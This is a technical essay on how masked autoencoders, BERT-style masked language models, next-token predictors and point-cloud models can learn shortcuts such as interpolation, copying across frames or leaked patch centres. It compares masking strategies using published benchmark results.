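He and colleagues also tried giving the mask tokens to the encoder. Linear-probing accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%, and fine-tuning accuracy from 84.9% to 84.2%. They attribute this to a mismatch between pretraining, where three quarters of the encoder's input would be mask tokens, and later use on whole photographs, which contain none. Both versions had the same target and share of hidden patches, so the 14-point drop in linear probing may have nothing to do with interpolation.

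The masking ratio had an even larger effect. Linear-probing accuracy rose steadily from 54.6% at the lowest ratio to 73.5% at a ratio of 75%. Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, call a very high ratio crucial, because the model could otherwise "cheat" by predicting patches from neighbouring pixels. The fine-tuning results support a weaker claim, since ratios from 40% to 80% all worked well and every ratio tested beat training from random weights. Features learned at a low ratio are evidently harder for a linear layer to use, but fine-tuning can make up most of the difference.

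When 75% of an image's patches are hidden at random, about 69% of the hidden patches away from the image's edge still share a side with a visible one, and about 91% touch one at least at a corner. When half the patches are hidden, about 94% of the hidden ones share a side with a visible one. Hiding more patches therefore makes interpolation less accurate but doesn't rule it out. Kaiming He and colleagues argue that their model does more than interpolate, because its outputs complete objects and scenes in ways that extending lines or textures could not. They inferred this from the pictures, and they hypothesise that this behaviour is linked to learning useful features.

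When the decoder had to predict only the 96 largest principal components of each patch, instead of all its pixel values, linear-probing accuracy fell to 72.3%. The drop was small, but it agrees with Balestriero and LeCun's finding that the components with little variance help recognition.

### Sharper pictures and worse features

Kaiming He and colleagues also changed the shape of the mask. Grid masking keeps one of every four patches in a regular pattern, and block masking removes large areas.

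| Mask | Share hidden | Training loss | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 75% | baseline | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| Regular grid | 75% | lower | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| Large blocks | 75% | higher | 63.9% | 82.8% |
| Large blocks | 50% | not given | 72.3% | 83.9% |

The grid gave a lower loss and sharper pictures than random masking, so someone choosing a mask by its loss or by looking at the reconstructions would have picked it, but its linear-probing accuracy was 7.5 points lower. In a regular lattice, every hidden patch away from the image's edge touches at least two visible ones, so there are always visible patches nearby to interpolate from.

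Choosing the hardest task would have been worse. Masking 75% of the image in blocks gave a higher loss, blurrier pictures and the lowest accuracy in the table. After fine-tuning, that network was only 0.3 points better than one trained from random weights (82.5%), so pretraining had barely helped. Neither a low loss nor a difficult task measures feature quality, and the losses are not really comparable because each mask creates a different prediction problem with a different minimum loss.

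Moderately larger gaps can help, however. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hiding single patches lets a model copy from visible patches nearby. They instead hid squares of 2 by 2 patches, still masking 75% of each image. They tested the features by classifying each ImageNet picture by the labels of the pictures with the most similar features. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 54.3%. Squares of 8 by 8 patches gave poor results, which they attribute to the hidden content being unpredictable.

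The correlation example suggests why there might be a best size. In the middle of a gap one patch wide, interpolation leaves 39% of the variance unexplained, and this rises to about 68% for two patches, 93% for four and over 99% for eight. Real images have longer-range structure than the example, but a square of 8 by 8 patches covers a quarter of a 256-pixel image, so masking 75% of the image leaves only one such square visible.

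Copying may not fully explain the low starting score. Yang and colleagues found that the best features in the original MAE came from about the 20th of the encoder's 32 layers, and they suspect that the later layers were acting as part of the decoder. When they deepened the decoder from 8 layers to 32 and kept the single-patch mask, accuracy on the same test rose from 35.3% to 55.8%, slightly higher than with the larger squares. Kaiming He and colleagues had seen a similar effect: linear-probing accuracy was 65.5% with one decoder layer and 73.5% with eight, while accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed. Poor features in the last layer may therefore mean that this layer has specialised in pixels and that earlier layers have better features. For estimating depth in a photograph, though, the larger squares helped far more than the deeper decoder, cutting the error from 0.431 to 0.362 rather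 than to 0.410.

### Interpolating from the whole image

Cao, Xu and Clifton (2022), in *How to Understand Masked Autoencoders*, deny that MAE infers each hidden patch merely from adjacent ones. Their argument rests on attention, the operation by which a transformer mixes information between tokens. For token $i$, attention computes

$$z_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad A_{ij}>0,\quad \sum_j A_{ij}=1,$$

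where $v_j$ is a list of numbers computed from token $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives it. They show that other weights, computed from the visible tokens alone, can give nearly the same result, with an error that shrinks as the number of patches grows. The features of a hidden patch are then a weighted sum over all the visible patches, near and far.

This does not establish how large the weights are. A sum that gives 97% of the weight to an adjacent patch and divides the rest among 48 others is also global in this sense. In one of the paper's simplifications, the weight is a Gaussian function of the difference between two position codes, so it shrinks as that difference grows. The paper's empirical evidence is a series of pictures of the decoder's successive layers for one photograph, and these do not show how much the distant patches contribute.

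The distance between a missing patch and the pixels used to fill it also does not show whether a model recognises the content. A network can restore missing brickwork by copying bricks from the far side of the wall, without representing the wall. It can also recognise a cat from one adjacent patch that shows an ear. Consistent with this, Bisulco and colleagues found that using more distant pixels did not reliably produce better features. The vectors $v_j$ are learned features rather than colours, so a weighted sum of them may carry information about objects or only about texture. Cao and colleagues' result therefore corrects the view that a model uses only adjacent patches, but it does not rule out a shortcut.

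### Copying from another frame

Video gives a model another source to copy from. If the camera and the scene are still, a patch hidden in one frame looks the same in the next. In *VideoMAE*, Tong, Song and colleagues (2022) warn that a model could learn to find these matches instead of learning what happens in the clip. To reduce redundancy, they take only every second or fourth frame of the original video. They then cut each 16-frame clip into tokens two frames deep and 16 pixels square, which gives 8 time steps with 196 positions each.

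Suppose the program hides 75% of these tokens at random. In a still scene, a hidden patch then has an 87% chance of being visible in at least one of the seven other time steps. Hiding 90% reduces the chance to 52%. VideoMAE hides 90% or more and also uses tube masking, which hides the same positions in every frame, so the chance falls to zero as long as nothing moves.

Motion weakens the protection that tube masking gives, because an object can leave the hidden area. *MGMAE* (2023) therefore estimates how each part of the picture moves and shifts the mask along with it. Without a tube, a model can copy moving content too. Xie and Alanwar measured how the variation in video divides by size and duration. Content that changes over time made up 57.5% of it, mostly in features that last two to four frames and are 16 to 64 pixels wide. They conclude that most of this content can be recovered from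 a visible token at the same position, immediately before or after the hidden one.

### Tubes against random masks

Tong and colleagues tested tube masking by fine-tuning on two sets of labelled videos. Something-Something V2 has 174 classes defined mainly by motion, while Kinetics-400 has 400 classes of human action that can often be identified from the setting. Working independently at about the same time, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on Kinetics with a larger network in *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners*. The first two columns of results below come from Tong and colleagues, and the last from Feichtenhofer and colleagues.

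| Mask | Share hidden | Something-Something, base network | Kinetics, base network | Kinetics, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 75% | 68.0% | 79.8% | – |
| Tube | 90% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Random | 90% | 68.3% | 79.5% | 84.4% |
| Blocks in space and time | 75% | – | – | 83.2% |
| Whole frames | 75% | – | – | 79.1% |
| Whole frames | 87.5% | 61.5% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| No pretraining | – | 32.6% | 68.8% | 71.4% |

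Tube masks scored 1.3 and 0.5 points higher than random masks in the first study and 0.9 points lower in the second. Pretraining with any of the masks beat training from random weights, by up to 37 points on Something-Something. The networks still learned a great deal with random masks, however much copying those masks allow.

The two groups disagree about whether a random mask reveals too much. In a still clip, a random mask that leaves 10% of the tokens visible reveals about 57% of the positions at some point in the clip, whereas a tube mask that hides 90% reveals only 10%. Tong and colleagues regard the extra information as leakage. Feichtenhofer and colleagues think that a tube mask with such a high ratio may keep too little information and make the task too difficult. Tong and colleagues attribute their smaller gain on Kinetics to its mostly stationary videos, for which modelling time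 matters less. But copying from other frames should be easiest in stationary videos, so one might expect a mask that prevents it to help more there.

The groups also give opposite explanations for the poor results of hiding whole frames. Tong and colleagues argue that the task is too easy because the model can find the missing patches in neighbouring frames. Feichtenhofer and colleagues argue that predicting the past and future from a few frames is too hard. In their experiments, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 75.4% when they hid seven of the eight time steps instead of six. This fits the second explanation better, since the one remaining time step is farther from most of the hidden ones. But the model could copy a static background from a single frame, so both explanations might be partly right.

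Later work has not settled on tubes. *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025) describes 4DS, a family of models that reconstruct pixels after 95% of the video is masked at random. One of them was pretrained on 170 million web videos, which shows that training at scale does not require tubes, though not that random masks are better. In *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), masks of several large blocks gave the best result for pixel reconstruction, at 72.5%, ahead of VideoMAE-style masking. Feichtenhofer and colleagues had found blocks slightly worse than tubes or random patches.

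Masks that follow motion have brought only small gains. In *TrackMAE* (2026), they raised accuracy from 46.0% to 46.6% on a version of Kinetics and from 52.2% to 52.6% on a version of Something-Something. Keeping the tube mask and also training the model to predict how points move through the clip raised accuracy more, to 48.9% and 55.7%. If copying across time were the main obstacle, a better mask should have helped more. Pixel reconstruction alone rewards the model for predicting motion only where that improves the colours it predicts.

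The effect of a mask also depends on the target. Iqbal, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners*, train a network to give similar features to a clip and a masked version of it, without restoring any pixels. They report that dropping whole frames improves the features, although it had been the worst choice for reconstructing pixels. Their network only has to recognise that the remaining frames belong to the same clip. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), many other video methods have also replaced pixel targets with learned features.

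Designers can also let the model copy but stop rewarding it for doing so. *NeighborMAE* (2026) pretrains on pairs of overlapping satellite images, where a pixel hidden in one image may be visible in the other. If the ground has not changed, the model can copy that pixel. The method calculates the error that copying would give for each such pixel and caps the pixel's loss at that value. Unchanged ground then contributes almost nothing to training, while places that differ between the images still count. Designers need to know where the copy is to set the cap, and here they do because the two images show the same locations.

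## What shortcuts does missing text allow?

Text is full of stock phrases, so a model can often fill a gap using only the words next to it. A model that sees "Kuala" before a gap can write "Lumpur" without using anything else in the sentence. The most common shortcut in images, blending what is on either side of the gap, doesn't work for text because blending two words doesn't produce the missing one.

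### Predicting a hidden word

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained a transformer to restore missing words, a task they called masked language modelling. It resembles the cloze test, in which people fill gaps in a passage. A program first cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments, then selects 15% of them at random. For each selected position, the network gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability. The loss is

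$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid\tilde{x})\right],$$

where $M$ is the set of selected positions, $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged text. A token adds nothing to the loss if the network gives it a probability of 1, and it adds 0.69 at a probability of one half. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each token really occurs in that context. As with pixels, any computation that gets these probabilities right will do.

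Earlier language models such as OpenAI's GPT predict each word using only the words to its left, so the input to a prediction never includes the answer. Devlin and colleagues wanted features that draw on both sides, but this lets the answer leak in if every word stays in place. Suppose the network must predict the fifth word, and the fifth position ignores its own input. In the first layer, the sixth position takes in information about the fifth word. In the second layer, the fifth position takes in that information from the sixth. The network could then reach a very low loss by copying the word, so the program has to remove it from the input.

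BERT replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture because mask tokens never appear in later tasks, a mismatch that also affected masked autoencoders when the encoder received mask tokens. The network still can't safely copy an ordinary word that appears at a selected position, because that word is the original only half the time, so it has to check the word against the context.

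### Split words and stock phrases

Many rare words are not in the vocabulary, so the program splits them into pieces. *PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "eigenvalue", which becomes "e-igen-val-ue". If the program hides only "igen", the network can restore it from the other three pieces, even in a sentence about matrices, without having learned anything about them. If each token has an independent 15% chance of being selected, the other three pieces are all selected along with "igen" only about once in 300 times.

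To measure the effect, Levine and colleagues shrank the vocabulary, which split more words into pieces. They compared BERT's random masking with whole-word masking, a later variant from BERT's developers that hides all the pieces of a word together. They tested both on SQuAD 2.0, in which a model must find the answer to a question in a passage or indicate that there is none. When the vocabulary was cut from 30,000 entries to 2,000, the score fell from 79.3 to 72.8 with random masking, but only from 79.7 to 77.6 with whole-word masking. Smaller pieces also mean that less text fits into the input, but this affected both methods.

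With the normal vocabulary, whole-word masking gained only 0.4 points, because that vocabulary splits few words. Phrases create many more easy gaps. "Editor in chief" is three whole words, and any two of them nearly determine the third.

Two earlier methods had hidden longer pieces of text. *ERNIE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) masked whole names and phrases but depended on other software to find them. *SpanBERT* (Joshi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) masked runs of adjacent words, choosing their length and position at random. Its large model scored 88.7 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 83.1 for BERT. *SpanBERT* also added a second training task, so the masking does not account for the whole gain. A random run often covers part of a phrase and some unrelated words next to it, which leaves the rest of the phrase visible as a clue.

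### Hiding phrases whole

Levine and colleagues looked for phrases whose words predict one another. For two words, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if the words were independent:

$$\operatorname{PMI}(w_1w_2)=\log\frac{p(w_1w_2)}{p(w_1)\,p(w_2)}.$$

Suppose a collection of a million words contains "boolean" 100 times, "algebra" 200 times and "boolean algebra" 50 times. If the two words occurred independently, the pair would have a probability of 0.0001 × 0.0002, or 2 in 100 million. Its actual probability is 50 in a million, which is 2,500 times higher, so its PMI is about 7.8. Seeing "boolean" raises the chance that the next word is "algebra" from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2. If "book" occurs 1,000 times, "is" 10,000 times and "book is" 20 times, the pair is only twice as common as expected by chance, and its PMI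 is 0.7.

Ranking phrases by pointwise mutual information (PMI) gives a different order than ranking them by frequency. In BERT's training text, "book is" occurs 34,772 times and "boolean algebra" only 849 times, but "boolean algebra" ranks about 16,000th by PMI and "book is" about 760,000th.

Extending the formula to longer phrases takes some care. If one simply divides by the product of all the single-word probabilities, "Kuala Lumpur is" gets a high score because its first two words belong together. Levine and colleagues instead consider every way of cutting a phrase into shorter pieces and keep the lowest score:

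$$\operatorname{PMI}_n(w_1\dots w_n)=\min_{\sigma}\,\log\frac{p(w_1\dots w_n)}{\prod_{s\in\sigma}p(s)},$$

where $\sigma$ is one way of cutting the phrase and $s$ is a piece. Cutting "Kuala Lumpur is" before "is" leaves two pieces that are almost independent, so the phrase falls from 43,000th to 1.6 millionth among three-word phrases. "Editor in chief" rises from 210,000th to 33,000th, since no cut leaves unrelated pieces.

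They ranked phrases of two to five words that occurred more than ten times and kept the top 800,000. These phrases contained about half of the tokens in the training text. During pretraining, the program treats each listed phrase as a single unit and selects units at random until it has covered 15% of the tokens. The table gives results for BERT models of the same size after a million training steps. RACE consists of questions from English exams, and GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks.

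| What the program hides | SQuAD 2.0 | RACE | GLUE | Single-token perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 79.6 | 66.2 | 83.1 | 2.96 |
| Random runs of words | 80.3 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 4.30 |
| Phrases, simple PMI | 81.3 | 67.8 | 84.1 | 7.35 |
| Phrases, lowest-cut PMI | 81.4 | 68.4 | 84.1 | 21.85 |

On SQuAD 2.0, PMI masking reached the final score of random runs after about half as many steps. The advantage depended on the amount of text. Random runs almost caught up when training continued on the same text for 2.4 million steps, but with over three times as much text, PMI masking again needed about half the training and finished 1.6 points ahead on the test set.

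The last column shows how well each model predicts one hidden token when all the others are visible. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely words. The model with the best scores on later tasks was by far the worst at this. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because its training rarely left a listed phrase only partly visible. Even so, choosing the model that best predicts single tokens would have meant choosing the one with the lowest SQuAD and RACE scores.

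Masking more of the text may be a simpler remedy. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) compared masking random tokens, random runs and PMI phrases at several ratios. When each method used its own best ratio, random tokens did as well as the others or better. Random masking was eight times as likely to hide an entire PMI phrase at 40% as at 15%, which made it about as likely to do so as PMI masking at 15%. These results support Levine and colleagues' view that partly visible phrases make the task too easy, but cast doubt on the need for a list of phrases.

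### How much context does a word need?

Even when whole phrases are hidden, a model may need only the nearby text to predict them. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters needed to predict the next token. They took documents of up to 7,000 tokens and first showed each model only the 32 tokens before a given point. They then lengthened this window until the model's first choice was the true next token, with a probability at least 0.2 above its second choice. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough.

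The researchers selected these cases because the model predicted the next word correctly and confidently with the full document, which probably excluded many of the words that are hardest to predict. They also tested, without using the true next word, how short a window could be and still give nearly the same probabilities as the whole document. Short windows were still enough in many cases, but less often than under the first measure. Under a stricter threshold, a sizeable group of predictions needed almost the full text.

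A short context is not a shortcut in itself, because ninety-six tokens span several sentences, and using them well may require grammar, reference and some knowledge of the subject. But the finding means that most of the training signal comes from predictions that reward attention to nearby text. Vakilian and colleagues changed how the models choose words, giving more weight to those that became likelier with the longer context. This improved the models' answers to questions about long documents.

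### Shuffled sentences

A model could also ignore word order and guess a missing word from the other words around it. "Doctor", "ward" and "patient" make "nurse" likely in any order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how far a model can get this way. They pretrained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on sentences with shuffled words, then fine-tuned it on normal text. For comparison, they trained one model with no information about word positions and another on words drawn at random according to their frequency.

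| Pretraining | Inference (MNLI) | Paraphrase (PAWS) | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1% | 94.5% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled sentences | 82.6% | 89.7% | 59.0% |
| Normal text, no positions | 63.4% | 57.2% | – |
| Random words | 71.9% | 58.6% | 65.4% |
| None | 65.7% | 56.6% | – |

MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and PAWS asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. Across the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling the pretraining sentences lowered the score by only 3.3 points on average, so knowing which words occur together in a sentence accounts for most of what pretraining contributes to these tasks. The models learned some of the necessary word order during fine-tuning, since accuracy on PAWS and several other tasks fell noticeably when Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too.

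The last column comes from a test without fine-tuning. The model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a hidden verb, with another noun between the verb and its subject. Guessing would give 50%. Pretraining on normal text gave 91.2%, so masked language modelling did teach this piece of grammar, although most of the later tasks hardly depended on it. (A second set of grammar tests gave a similar though smaller gap, and a third gave almost none.)

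*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) found that the shuffled text kept some of its original order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before cutting them into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed in order, with "igen" still following "e". Short sentences also often kept some neighbouring words together by chance. A simple classifier using the shuffled model's features could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the normal model and 50% for the model without positions.

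Ravishankar and colleagues also chose harder tasks. To work out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader needs to know who explained and who listened. On this kind of task and several others that depend on context, the shuffled model fell 8.1 points behind on average, compared with only 1.75 points on two other tasks from the same collection. The small loss that Sinha and colleagues found therefore reflects their choice of tasks as much as the model.

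Another reply is that shuffling removes less information than it seems to. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to find the most likely order for the words in a jumbled sentence. Reordering the words recovered most or all of the performance lost to shuffling on GLUE tasks. Sinha and colleagues had anticipated this reply, objecting that grammar concerns a sentence's actual order, which need not be the most likely one. For example, a language model would probably reorder a shuffled "man bites dog" as "dog bites man".

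Word order also matters more for reconstruction when more of the text is masked. In *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022), a model without position information restored a single hidden token about as well as BERT, but fell further behind as more tokens were hidden. BERT itself is still sensitive to order. *Out of Order* (2020) cites an experiment by Ettinger in which shuffling the context reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting missing words by a factor of 1.3 to 2.

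### Copying along a path

Most large language models are trained to predict the next word using only the text before it, instead of filling gaps. During training, that text includes the earlier part of any answer they are learning to give. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a task in which training with access to the earlier part of the answer is harmful.

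In one example task, a map has five roads leading out from a centre, each passing through four towns that lie on no other road. The model receives a jumbled list of all the links between neighbouring towns, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one road. It must write the towns on the way from the centre to the goal in order. Only the first town requires a decision. The simplest method is to trace the links back from the goal to the centre.

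During training, the model predicts each town after seeing the true towns before it. From the second town onwards, it can find the link that starts at the previous town and copy the other end. This predicts three of the four towns without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

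Once the model has learned to copy, only predicting the first town still trains it to trace a road backwards. Tracing takes three steps here, and one wrong step makes the final answer useless. If each step had ten candidate operations, a learner would need at most 30 trials with feedback on every step, but might need 1,000 with feedback only on the final result. The latter number grows exponentially with the length of the road.

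The experiments matched this account. Two transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, fitted up to 200,000 training maps perfectly, but on new maps they chose a road at random. With five roads, such a model finds the whole route 20% of the time, although it predicts 80% of towns correctly when given the true earlier towns. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first town, the models followed that road to its end almost every time, whatever the goal. Models that had to write the route backwards solved the task easily, because every town then has only one possible successor. Replacing the revealed answer with meaningless tokens also worked on some of the smaller maps, but often left the model unable to fit even its training data.

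Next-word training always reveals the previous town, whereas a random mask sometimes hides it, and the model must then use the goal or a more distant town. In the star-and-moon example, the shortcut passed every test on similar pictures, but here the model plainly fails on any new map. The copying rule itself is still correct on new maps, but learning it uses up the examples that might have taught the model to plan.

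### Is copying to blame?

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) trained models to predict only the first town, which left nothing to copy. These models also failed, so copying does not directly prevent models from learning the first step. That step is hard to learn by itself, and a model that copies the other towns loses the help that predicting them could have provided.

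In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) later made the task learnable with ordinary next-word training by hiding or replacing some of the revealed towns. If the model must predict the third town without seeing the second, it can trace the road part of the way back from the goal, and so practise some of the steps it needs to predict the first town. Training succeeded less often as the maps grew, but Frydenlund concludes that the task gives little support to the claim that next-word prediction is unsuited to planning.

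The amount and type of training data also matter. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave next-word models new maps throughout training. The models learned the task, but the number of maps they needed rose steeply with map size. Frydenlund had also used new maps, but ordinary training failed. One likely reason for the difference is that Trainin and colleagues also trained their models to predict the map itself, which they found essential.

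Another approach is to have the model predict several upcoming words at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maps with two roads. Accuracy stayed at 50% with next-word training but reached 100% when the model predicted one extra town. On maps that branch at every town, where copying from the previous town no longer works, next-word models improved with more data, but predicting several towns was still better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-word training to 87.5% with seven words predicted at once, but on an arithmetic game it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. The benefit therefore goes beyond blocking the shortcut, but it is not guaranteed. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that this method failed on a larger map with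 five roads, where training a model to rank upcoming words by how soon they appear succeeded completely.

It is less clear whether the problem matters for ordinary writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels may learn to resolve a conflict from the backstory without learning to plan the backstory in advance, but they did not test this. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (*Roll the dice & look before you leap*, 2025) found that training models to predict several words at once gave more varied and original output, again on small artificial tasks. Models that write out intermediate steps before answering can also avoid having to make the hard choice first.

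### Filling gaps in any order

Masked diffusion language models extend BERT's task of predicting hidden text to generating new text. In training, the share of text hidden varies from almost none to almost all. To write, the model starts with a row of mask tokens and replaces them over several rounds, in any order. Trainin and colleagues found that such models solve the road task by filling in the route from the goal back to the centre. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also reports nearly perfect accuracy on the task, but says training was unstable.

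These models still rely more on nearby text. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, LLaDA and Dream, on multiple-choice questions that required inferring a rule, such as "choose the adjective", from examples. Each prompt contained 10 useful examples and 40 irrelevant ones. Accuracy was highest when the useful examples were next to the masked answer and fell as they were placed farther away, regardless of where the question appeared in the prompt.

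Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the loss leads models to favour nearby words. It divides each text's error by the share of tokens hidden, so a hidden token counts nine times as much when 10% of the text is missing as when 90% is. When only 10% is missing, nearby words are usually enough to predict a hidden token. But a text with 90% hidden also has nine times as many hidden tokens, so the two kinds of text have about equal weight overall. The researchers did not test their explanation by changing the weights. Next-word models trained on similar text also favour nearby words, so the cause may be the text itself, where a short context is often enough to predict a word.

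Adding unused mask tokens after the question steadily lowered LLaDA's accuracy, even though these tokens carry no information. Dream, built from a next-word model, lost only 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks. Much of the effect on LLaDA disappeared after further training that penalised it for changing its prediction when the number of masks changed.

### Why text models learn so much anyway

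BERT was trained with the simplest of these masks, and it still set new records on eleven language tasks. One reason is that easy gaps soon have little effect on training. When a model gives "igen" a probability of 0.99, that token adds only 0.01 to the loss, while a word with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. The easy token also has about a ninetieth as much influence on the next adjustment to the scores at its position. Training time spent on it is largely wasted, but the model still learns from the harder words. This fits the finding that PMI masking mainly saved time and added only a point or two to the final scores.

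The road task is an exception because it has no steps of intermediate difficulty between its easy steps and its hard one. Ordinary text has gaps of every difficulty. A model can fill some using only the rest of the phrase, while others require the subject of the sentence or a fact from the previous page. Learning to fill one kind of gap can help the model fill the next. Words also carry more meaning than pixels, whose values largely repeat those of their neighbours, so even a crude guess from the surrounding words requires some knowledge of which things go together.

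That knowledge is itself useful, for instance for sorting documents by subject. Fine-tuning accounts for part of most of these scores, but the verb test involved no fine-tuning, and the model trained on normal text chose correctly nine times out of ten.

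## How can the answer reach the decoder by an unintended route?

Some designs give the decoder information that nobody meant to supply, or let it restore the hidden part without using the encoder's features. By contrast, a language model that writes "Lumpur" after "Kuala" is using text that its designers meant it to see. Engineers usually keep only the encoder after pretraining, so later tasks can't use what the decoder learned to do without it.

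### Cutting up a cloud of points

The best-studied case in pretraining involves 3D point clouds. A point cloud is a list of points on an object's surface, each with three coordinates. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds, and software can sample them from computer-designed models. The points have no grid or fixed order, so a program can't cut them into squares as it does a photograph.

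Point-MAE, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, adapts the masked autoencoder to this data. In the usual setup, the program takes 1,024 points per object and chooses 64 of them as centres. It starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those already chosen, which spreads the centres over the whole surface. The 32 points nearest to each centre form a patch. The program then subtracts the centre's coordinates from every point in the patch. What remains describes only the local shape, such as a flat piece or an edge, while the centre records where on the object that piece lies. (The 64 patches hold 2,048 points between them, twice as many as the cloud contains, so they overlap, and a hidden patch may share points with a visible one.)

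The decoder receives the encoder's features for the visible patches and, for each hidden patch, a mask token and the patch's centre. It must output the missing points. Because the points have no order, the loss compares two sets, using a measure known as the Chamfer distance:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{a\in P}\min_{b\in Q}\lVert a-b\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{b\in Q}\min_{a\in P}\lVert a-b\rVert^2,$$

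where $P$ is the predicted set and $Q$ the true one. The first sum grows when a predicted point is far from every true point, and the second when part of the true patch has no predicted point nearby.

The image decoder built by He and colleagues also receives the positions of the hidden patches, but these reveal nothing about the picture because each is a row and a column in a grid that is the same for every photograph. In a point cloud, by contrast, the patch centres lie on the object itself. An aeroplane's centres run along its wings and body, forming a coarse model of it. When the program hides 60% of the patches, the decoder still receives all 64 centres. It can use neighbouring centres to estimate the slope of the surface, then scatter points along it. On a table top, the neighbouring centres all have the same height, so the decoder can restore a hidden patch almost perfectly with a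 flat disc of points at that height, and the network does not need to identify the table.

### Reconstruction without an encoder

Zhang, Zhang and Yan (2024), in *PCP-MAE*, tested how well a decoder can restore shapes from the centres alone. They removed the encoder and trained Point-MAE with a masking ratio of 100%, so the decoder received the centres but no patches. After training on ShapeNet, which contains about 51,300 clean computer models of objects, the decoder still restored the shapes well. They saw the same effect on ScanObjectNN, a dataset of real scans with missing parts and background clutter.

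The decoder can't reconstruct a photograph when every patch is hidden, because its input is then identical for all photographs. It can produce only one output, at best the average of the training photographs.

The evidence for point clouds consists of sample reconstructions, with no measurement of how much the error rises without the encoder. Because these decoders had no encoder, the test shows that a decoder can do much of the reconstruction from the centres, which leaves the encoder less to contribute. It doesn't show that the decoder of an ordinary Point-MAE ignores the features it receives.

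Image decoders also start from positions. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective* (Yue, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applied the same mask to many photographs and compared the attention weights of the hidden positions. In the first decoder layer, the weights were almost the same for every photograph, with an average similarity of up to 0.9, because mask tokens differ only in position. In later layers, the similarity dropped and attention moved to objects near the masked area. Position helps an image decoder find the relevant visible patches, but the content has to come from those patches' features.

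Yue and colleagues also tested complete leakage by removing the mask. Linear-probing accuracy on ImageNet fell from 55.4% to 5.7%, and fine-tuning accuracy was 78.7%, almost the same as starting from random weights (78.6%).

### Predicting the centres

In PCP-MAE, Xiangdong Zhang and colleagues' remedy, an added module predicts the centres of the hidden patches, and the decoder receives these predictions instead of the true centres. The module shares the encoder's weights and takes as input the visible patches with their centres and the contents of the hidden patches without theirs.

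This creates a new risk, because the module has seen the hidden patches. If the reconstruction loss could train the module through its predictions, the module might learn to encode a patch's shape in the numbers meant to describe its position. PCP-MAE therefore blocks the gradient (the signal for how to change each weight to lower the loss) where the predicted centres enter the decoder, so only the error in the centres trains those predictions. Without the block, accuracy on the hardest version of ScanObjectNN fell from 90.35% to 87.36%.

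The table shows the effect of each part of the method on that dataset, after fine-tuning.

| Pretraining task | Hidden centres given to the decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.93% |
| Predict centres only | – | 88.13% |
| Reconstruct only | true | 88.65% |
| Reconstruct and predict centres | true | 89.38% |
| Reconstruct and predict centres | predicted | 90.35% |

Even with the true centres leaking to the decoder, pretraining by reconstruction scored 4.7 points higher than no pretraining, so Point-MAE's encoder learns a good deal despite the leak. Predicting the centres as an extra task added 0.7 points, even though the decoder still received the true ones. Giving the decoder the predicted centres instead added another point, which is the best estimate here of how much the leak itself lowered the score.

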